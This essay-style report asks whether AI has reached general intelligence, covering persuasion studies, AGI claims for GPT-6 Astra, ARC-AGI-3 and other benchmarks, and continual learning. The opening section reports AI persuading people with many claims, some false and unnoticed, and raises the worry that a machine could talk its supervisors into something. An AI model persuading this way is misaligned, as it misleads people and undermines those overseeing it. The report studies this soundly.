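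Persuasion is also where machines have had some of their clearest success against people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), volunteers discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and a comparison group chatted about something unrelated. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

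The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The claims didn't need to be true to persuade people, and volunteers were poor at noticing false ones.

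In another experiment, volunteers could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The effect of AI on political attitudes also faded over 5 to 10 months, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

All of these exchanges were in text and between strangers, and persuading people with a large number of claims is not good evidence that a machine understands them. Although the volunteers rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, they were judging how it came across. But if the worry is that a machine could talk its supervisors into something, it hardly matters whether it uses insight or many plausible claims.

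### The claims that AGI has arrived

When GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Both men lead companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition of AGI or a test that Astra had passed.

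AGI Society therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed, though it stresses that none of these is generally accepted. They range from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to making coffee and Nilsson's requirement that a machine be able to do people's jobs. Astra has strong results in some areas. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. Other abilities on the proposed lists have not been tested directly in Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test of originality, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

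It also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems do. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had helped to formalise and check the proof. This distinction matters for claims about Astra itself, but it would matter less for a product that passed each task to whichever model was best at it, because Burnell and colleagues would test that product as a single system.

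Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had proposed earlier. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The test has the advantage of setting the pass mark in advance, which neither Huang nor Brockman did.

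The more careful case for AGI had appeared in *Nature* seven months earlier, before Astra existed. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that it does. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" by reasonable standards. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they use no single test but look for increasingly demanding evidence, as we do when we judge a person:

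- The lowest level requires basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues say that the best language models meet the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all humans. Their evidence, according to Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, includes gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scientific hypotheses that later held up in experiments, and an imitation game in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.

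Chen and colleagues are right that a fair standard cannot require more of machines than of people, but their comparison with how we judge a person is the weak point. When a person wins an olympiad medal, we can safely assume that she will remember next week what she learned today. We can't assume that of a machine whose abilities are uneven. Chen and colleagues can reply that many features of human thinking are not essential to intelligence, and the example of deafness shows that this is sometimes true. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that falls behind people in even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence. A model that solves PhD-level problems but remembers nothing from one week to the next could meet Chen and colleagues' standard, but it would fail Burnell and colleagues' standard.

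## Solving unfamiliar problems

The case for calling today's systems generally intelligent rests mostly on how well they solve problems. But a system can win an olympiad medal either by practicing on thousands of similar questions or by working out how to solve problems unlike any it has seen before.

### Problem-solving as search

In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied both computers and human thinking, began to describe problem-solving as a search. For them, a problem has a starting state, a goal, and a set of moves that turn one state into another. A solution is a sequence of moves from the start to the goal. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, follows Simon in calling such a problem "well-structured" if it also has a definite test for whether a proposed solution works. Chess and sliding-tile puzzles are both well-structured.

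There are usually too many paths to try them all, so a solver also needs a way to choose promising ones. The General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw, used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked the most important difference, and looked for a move that would reduce it. If something blocked that move, the program made removing the obstacle a smaller goal and applied the same procedure to it.

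The Tower of Hanoi is a good puzzle to try this on. A small, a medium and a large disc sit on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to get all three to peg C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move while the other two are on top of it or on peg C, so the smaller goal is to get both onto peg B. For that, the medium disc has to go to B, and the small disc is in its way. At last there is a move the program can make:

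1. Small disc to C.
2. Medium disc to B.
3. Small disc to B, on top of the medium one.
4. Large disc to C.
5. Small disc to A.
6. Medium disc to C.
7. Small disc to C.

The third move takes the small disc off C, the peg where it has to end up. A program following a cruder rule, such as always getting more discs onto C, would reject that move and get stuck. With three discs, a program could check all 27 legal arrangements. Means-ends analysis still works with twenty discs, which have about 3.5 billion arrangements.

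People told the General Problem Solver what counted as a state or a move, and which moves reduced which differences. Making these choices can be the hardest part of a problem, as Roitblat shows with an old checkerboard puzzle. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A program could try arrangements one after another, but even the full board has over 12 million. Someone who thinks about the colours can see at once that the dominoes cannot cover the board. Every domino covers one black square and one red one, but the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Psychologists call this an insight problem, because a solver can work for hours without getting measurably closer and then finish in seconds after seeing the problem differently.

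### Reasoning written out in tokens

When a language model works on a problem, its state is the text so far, including the problem and any working, and each new line of working is a move. The probabilities that the network gives to possible next tokens guide its choice of moves. When a model writes that a case leads to a contradiction and starts on another, it is backtracking, much as a search program would. It has no list of moves, but can draw them from anything it has read, including the colouring trick for dominoes. These moves aren't guaranteed to be valid, and an invalid step in a proof can be just as fluent as a valid one, so the working has to include checking.

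Reinforcement learning improves the guide by making the steps in successful attempts more likely. Some of those steps are irrelevant, but a useful habit, such as checking an answer by putting it back into the equation, appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training on many thousands of problems strengthens it.

More inference compute allows longer paths or more of them. If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including a right answer. The model still needs some way to identify the right answer. Attempts by the same model are also not really independent. If the problem requires an idea that the model never produces, a thousand attempts may be no better than one.

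### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that most tests of AI measure skill at particular tasks when they should measure intelligence, which he thought was how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his measure divides the skill a system gains by the knowledge it started with plus the experience it needed, and it gives more credit for skill at tasks unlike those the system has met.

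Two programs could start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after fifty games and the other after five million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. A developer with enough money can bring the second program to that level by generating games until hardly any situation is new to it, but has to pay to generate more games if the rules change.

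Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, gives an average human time of about 30 seconds per puzzle in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that didn't write out their reasoning did badly however large they became. The breakthrough came in 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. The Decoder reported that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

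The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent such puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the working that led to correct solutions, and repeat this millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. But the model's working referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code ARC uses. Its training had evidently included ARC puzzles, though we can't tell from this how much they helped.

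*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models work only where their training covers the subject well and answers can be checked exactly. It claims that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the subject in this way. This overstates the difference, since a person who knows no chemistry cannot reason far about a reaction either. But people can learn an unfamiliar game in a few minutes without instructions, and ARC Prize built its next test around that ability.

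### What a player has to do in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games that ARC Prize designed to be unlike existing ones. At each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action, or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The games rely only on ideas that ARC Prize expects everyone to have, such as that objects persist, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. They use no letters, numbers or familiar symbols.

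The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and has to win. It does not explain what the keys do, which shape the player controls or what counts as winning. The model has to press keys to find out, form a theory of the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing a, the number of actions the AI took, with h, a human baseline:

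S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Thinking doesn't lower an AI's score, because only actions that affect the game count. If the human baseline is 20 actions and an AI takes 32, including 12 extra to find out what the keys do, it scores (20/32)² = 0.39, or 39%. Because the ratio is squared, the score drops quickly with extra actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent needing twice the human number of actions keeps only 25% of the credit. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number, when finishing the level would score 4%. The formula seems to contain an error for players who use fewer actions than the baseline, since it would allow a score of 1.15², or 132%, while the accompanying text sets a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a rival set-up for playing the games, gives the formula as min(1.15, (h/a)²), where h is the human number of actions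 and a is the AI's. This version matches the text.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. An AI that matched people on the first two levels, reached 39% on the third and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.39)/15, or about 28%.

The often-repeated human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 does not describe a typical person. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median result among people who completed it, so those who gave up don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in a lower human score.

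### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. A system that completed only the introductory level of each five-level game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra then got two very different results in September, with the same weights and on the same 55 private games, but with different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself from turn to turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense older material when the conversation gets long.

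| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many of the failures with the Standard harness therefore came from losing track of earlier work. Astra could evidently discover the rules of nearly all these games, since it did so when it could build on its earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than without the adapter at maximum effort. Because the "none" setting left so little hidden reasoning to preserve, much of that gain probably came from having a longer record of the game.

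The harness explains only part of Astra's score, which also required a better model. OpenAI had tried similar settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and raised its score on the easier public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's. A widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used scores from different harnesses. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

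ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and it believes a future AGI should cope without special support. The score with the adapter is more relevant to what OpenAI's product can do. The adapter contains no advice about the games, whereas outside researchers built some harnesses with a few of the public games in mind. One of those harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a public game but left it at 0% on another.

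In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that machines, even when they won, would need far more exploration than people. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should follow. In a separate trial, where it could also write and run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards. It then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols and compare its predictions with what actually happened. Newell and Simon had to give their program its states and moves, whereas Astra worked out both for itself, in a small world, and then wrote its own search program.

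Astra passed Chollet's test of efficiency when measured by actions alone. But his full measure also counts the knowledge a system starts with, and ARC-AGI-3 does not account for training. Astra had seen vastly more text than any person could read. People also bring prior knowledge, from years of experience with objects and games, and nobody has a good way to compare the two. ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out the cost of thinking. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

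ARC Prize warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Every game has fixed rules, actions that always have the same effect, and a definite way to win, and a new employee can't count on any of these.

### Harder mathematics and longer tasks

FrontierMath tests depth instead. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for Astra. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI, which runs it, corrected it in between after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so each is worth more than two percentage points. Mathematicians wrote each problem to have a definite answer that a computer could check, so solving one is a different challenge from finding a result that nobody knew to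 be true.

METR's time horizons measure something closer to a day's work. METR gives an AI many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve that relates this time to the AI's chance of success. A simple version of the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the AI has a 50% chance of success. METR's January 2026 figures for h were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated h to be at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

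Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most jobs, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If β is 1, for example, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes, although a simple curve is unreliable that far from the data. The 80% horizon has also been growing quickly, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that it was doubling every 4.2 months.

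A 16-hour horizon applies to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and a way to score the result. It doesn't mean that the AI works for 16 hours, or that it can do half of all jobs that take two days. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the test has become a poor guide to the best models.

### Who frames the problem

Roitblat thinks people solve most of each problem before the machine starts. They choose the problem, the training data, the design of the network and the measure of success, and often write the prompt. He cites a study that compared doctors with a language model working "standalone", though the researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt. He argues that the machine is left only to adjust numbers by a known procedure. He also doubts that a model could solve an insight problem whose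 answer is not already on the web, because it cannot switch to a new approach unless someone has designed that approach into it.

Much of this argument would also imply that people don't solve problems. Evolution and teachers supplied a mathematician's brain and training, but we still say that she solved the problem. Roitblat was also writing in 2025, before Astra inferred the goals of games that no website explained and changed its programs as it discovered new rules. Those results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models only follow an approach somebody gave them.

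Roitblat's point about choosing and framing problems is stronger. His example is protecting Venice from the sea, where engineers could raise the city, build flood barriers, or concentrate on reducing carbon emissions. They have no agreed list of options, and nobody can say for certain afterwards whether the chosen one was best. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to find the goal, but its designers guaranteed that there was one and that the player would know when it had won. FrontierMath and METR's tasks leave even less of the problem to frame. Success on these tests can't refute Roitblat's point, because a problem has to be well-structured before anyone can score it automatically. Much of reinforcement learning also requires well-structured problems, so models get the least practice at the kind he has in mind. This does not prove that they are bad at such problems, and some of the skill they gain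 from well-structured ones may well carry over.

### Failures on close variants

A model that solves one problem and then fails a slightly different one may never have understood the first. Some models still did this in 2026. According to BestHub's *Why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game in 37 steps while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. That theory misled it on the second level, where it had to match shapes precisely. In another game, it correctly found that movements were mirrored, but on the next level it made up a rule about drilling. These diagnoses need some caution because ARC Prize had other AI systems read through the models' reasoning to find the mistakes, as its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains. Astra's later results show that such failures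 are not inherent in language models.

Better evidence about newer models comes from a Google test of 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried it on 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*. In one question, models are given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of individual questions correctly and could get at least one variant right in every group. But they got all four right in only 86% of groups on average.

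Simple arithmetic explains most of what looks like shallow understanding here. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all four questions in a group right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. If the best models had memorized answers to particular questions and couldn't solve the variants, they should have made far more errors on individual questions. They seem able to solve these problems but make occasional mistakes. The same can't be said of the weakest models, some of which got all four variants right in fewer than a fifth of groups.

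About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects in a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A model that starts from a wrong count will not fix its answer by reasoning longer. Occasional mistakes also matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent that gets each simple step right 97% of the time, but can't notice and correct its errors, will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 22% of the time.

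## Learning and remembering from experience

A person who makes an occasional mistake at work usually hears about it and makes it less often. A language model's weights stay fixed during use, so it starts its next session as likely to make the mistake as before. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. These models lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing what they learned earlier.

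Suppose a wholesaler hires a new bookkeeper. In her first month she learns facts (one supplier leaves the tax off its invoices) and preferences (her manager dislikes long emails). She learns the accounting software, then has to relearn half of it when the firm switches programs in the third week. She also starts to notice when an invoice looks wrong, though she can't fully explain how. Engineers who want an AI agent to improve at the same job can keep its whole history in the context window, have it save notes, or train its weights further.

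### Keeping the month in the context window

The simplest substitute for learning is to never end the session, so that every invoice, email and correction stays in the context window. As the network computes each new token, a mechanism called attention compares the current position with all the earlier ones and draws most heavily on those that seem relevant. When the supplier sends a second invoice, attention can pick out the manager's correction of the first, and the agent adds the tax this time, even though its weights have not changed.

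This method keeps the exact wording, including details that nobody expected to matter, but it gets expensive. If the job produces 50,000 tokens a day, twenty working days fill a window of a million tokens, which is about the most that several current models accept. An agent that calls the model 100 times a day makes 2,000 calls in that time, with half a million tokens in the window on average, for a total of a billion input tokens. Providers can store and reuse some of the computation, but a longer history still costs more. The model may also overlook relevant information in the window. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that performance can depend strongly on where that information appears in a long input.

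When the window fills up, the harness usually replaces older material with a summary, which can leave out details the agent needs later. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reports that Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. A summary of the bookkeeping job might keep the rule about the supplier's tax but drop the exception for exports. If the session ends and nobody has saved anything, the agent loses everything from that month.

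### Saving notes and finding them again

Notes outlast the session. A typical system works like this:

1. After a task, the model writes down a short lesson, such as "this supplier omits tax".
2. The harness stores the lesson in a file or database.
3. When a new task arrives, a search program looks for related notes, by matching keywords or by comparing lists of numbers that represent meaning.
4. The harness puts the closest matches into the context window.

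Notes take little storage space, and the manager can read and correct them. They can also remain useful if the wholesaler changes models. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that lessons from one model's work were useful to another, and vice versa.

But notes contain only what the agent managed to put into words, which probably excludes most of the bookkeeper's feel for a suspicious invoice. The program may also fail to find the note about the supplier's tax if the supplier starts trading under a new name. And once the firm changes its software, every note about the old software is misleading until the agent corrects or deletes it.

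Good notes can still help a lot. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that extracts one to three lessons from each attempt at a task and merges similar ones into guidelines. They tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks across simulated apps. With all 191 guidelines in its context, the share of tasks that the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed rose by 9.5 percentage points. The share of scenarios in which it completed every variant of a task rose by 16.1 points. Not every model can use so many guidelines, and Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model.

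### Training the weights, and forgetting

The remaining option is to turn the month's work and the manager's corrections into training examples and adjust the weights. The agent can then use what it has learned without searching for it, and it might pick up habits that nobody could state as a rule. Training takes computing time, and someone has to prepare and check the examples. Each firm also needs its own version of the model, or at least its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. Engineers can't delete an outdated procedure from the weights as they would delete a note. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model can also easily recite a newly trained fact but has more trouble using it. For example, the agent might correctly answer a question about the supplier's tax and still enter the next invoice wrongly.

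The best-known danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. A network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Training on invoices moves each weight in whatever direction reduces errors on invoices, even if this makes the model worse at French, because the new data has no French examples to counteract the change. Researchers have known about the problem since 1989. Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of it, but someone has to keep the old examples, and their number grows with every task. A model's developer can do this, but a wholesaler that rents the model doesn't have its training data.

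Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy that does not replay old examples, called elastic weight consolidation. When a network that has learned task A starts on task B, the training program minimises:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the error on task A would rise if that weight moved, and λ sets how much task A matters overall. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25 if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.0125 if Fᵢ is 0.1. Training therefore mostly changes weights that matter little for task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that hold each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights.

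They trained one network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way, and its errors grew only modestly as tasks accumulated. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, giving up to one point per game for play at human level. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because learning one game ruined the others, but with the springs the network learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, though it makes new tasks slightly harder to learn. The method is much harder to apply to a language model, because "task A" is then everything the model learned in pre-training, and engineers would have to estimate how important each weight is for all of it.

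### Newer ways of changing the weights

Raw documents are poor training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-weight model on questions about passages of text that it could not see while answering. Without training on the passages, it answered 32.7% correctly. Training on the passages raised this only to 33.5%. When the model first wrote out implications of each passage and trained on those as well, it reached 39.7%.

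They then used reinforcement learning to improve the writing. The model produced several sets of implications for each passage, a program trained a separate copy of the model on each set, and the model learned to write more like the sets whose copies answered questions most accurately. Accuracy rose to 47.0%, slightly higher than with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

The method, known as SEAL, also raised a tiny model's success rate on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 from 20% to 72.5%. But the final test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had chosen ones the model could solve with the right training settings. Testing each set of implications took 30 to 45 seconds. More seriously, the model's performance on earlier passages gradually fell as it studied new ones, because SEAL did nothing to prevent this.

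Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) changes the network's design by adding blocks of memory that update at different speeds. In its experimental model, Hope, fast blocks can absorb the current conversation while slow ones preserve older knowledge. For the bookkeeping agent, today's invoice might alter only the fast blocks, while a month-long pattern would reach the slower ones. The paper reports benefits from the extra memory levels on tests such as finding facts in long documents, but these tests differ greatly from a month of bookkeeping.

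*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) presents a way to use in-context learning to reduce forgetting. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees an expert's demonstration in its context window. Another copy, the student, attempts the task without the demonstration, and training moves its answers toward the teacher's. Because the teacher is the same model with one example added, its answers are close to the student's own, so the weights don't need to change much. This method gave better results on new tasks and much less forgetting than training directly on the expert's answers. A single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

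Quick updates during use have worked much less well. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), researchers took away most of a long document from a 27-billion-weight model, and its score on one retrieval test fell by 47 points. Updating some of its weights on the whole document beforehand recovered almost none of that loss, and the updates changed the score by no more than two points on each of five such tests. After a single update on a new fact, the model still answered as if it had never seen the fact. People can often remember something after reading it once, but at present a model seems to need rewritten material and repeated training to store the same thing in its weights.

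### How much experience people and machines need

A child who hears 10 million words a year, a generous estimate, will have heard 100 million by age ten. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child heard.

Driving shows a similar gap. Learners in Britain typically have about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice before they pass the test, which might amount to 1,500 miles. By 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and billions more in simulation. The road miles alone are about 13,000 times the learner's. Part of that driving was done to prove that the cars were safe, and Waymo has to meet a higher standard than a new driver, so the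 gap in learning alone is smaller.

These comparisons leave out what people start with. A seventeen-year-old learner has spent years watching things move and guessing what other people will do, with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, pre-training is the machine's equivalent of evolution and childhood together, and the fair comparison is how quickly each learns something new afterwards. Models look far better by that measure, since a few examples in the context window are often enough for a new task, and on ARC-AGI-3 GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

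The reply is a good one, but evolution cannot have given us the equivalent of 27 trillion words. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it stores at most about 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is more than a thousand times larger. The genome has little room for specific knowledge, so we must inherit mostly a good way of learning. If so, evolution explains why people need so little experience, but it doesn't show that machines have an equally good method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

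### Is this the main missing ability?

Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors also had faults at first, but they improved by noticing what worked. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about it. In his view, nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became.

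He therefore expected current models to replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment if AI progress stopped. He put even odds on AI learning office jobs as easily as people do by 2032. In an excerpt in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he added that companies were paying to train models in advance to use browsers and Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they couldn't. His second claim is stronger than his first, because employers pay more for people who are already trained, even though people can learn on the job.

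Silver and Sutton (2025) likewise write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that language models have mostly worked in short episodes, with little or nothing carried from one to the next, whereas people and animals live in a single stream of experience that lasts for years. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They expect agents to surpass human knowledge by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and produced a hundred million more by trial and error. But AlphaProof learned this way during training, as today's reasoning models do, and such training does not teach an agent how one particular wholesaler works.

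Silver and Sutton count adaptation within the context as learning, as well as changes to the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that an agent can learn through its memory while the model stays the same, provided the agent also improves how it manages that memory. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep more of its earlier work, which supports this view. The saxophone comparison is also weaker for office work than for music, since much of what a bookkeeper learns can be written down.

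Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested the idea more directly. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, and it scores better if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of the agent's knowledge becomes wrong, much like the bookkeeper's change of software. They measure learning by comparing the agent's average score with experience, E, with its score when it starts every question afresh, F:

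gain = (E − F) / (maximum score − F)

An agent that scored 40% from a fresh start and 55% with experience would have gained 15 of the 60 percentage points still available, or 25%. The best system's gain was about the same.

| Way of remembering | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
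| Mem0, which retrieves ten notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, a growing playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Nothing in Asawa and colleagues' table clearly beats plain context, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, so their conclusion that plain context beats systems built for memory is slightly too strong. The more important finding is that agents often kept early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed they were wrong. The evidence was already in the context window, so a longer window or a better search would not have helped. Stronger models have come out since, and the tasks are only tens of problems long.

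The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, used newer models and longer jobs. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. The agents kept their notes and other saved material from task to task, but their weights stayed fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments, and it completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores include one chance to revise each failed submission after feedback, which raised the completion rates of the 17 systems by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

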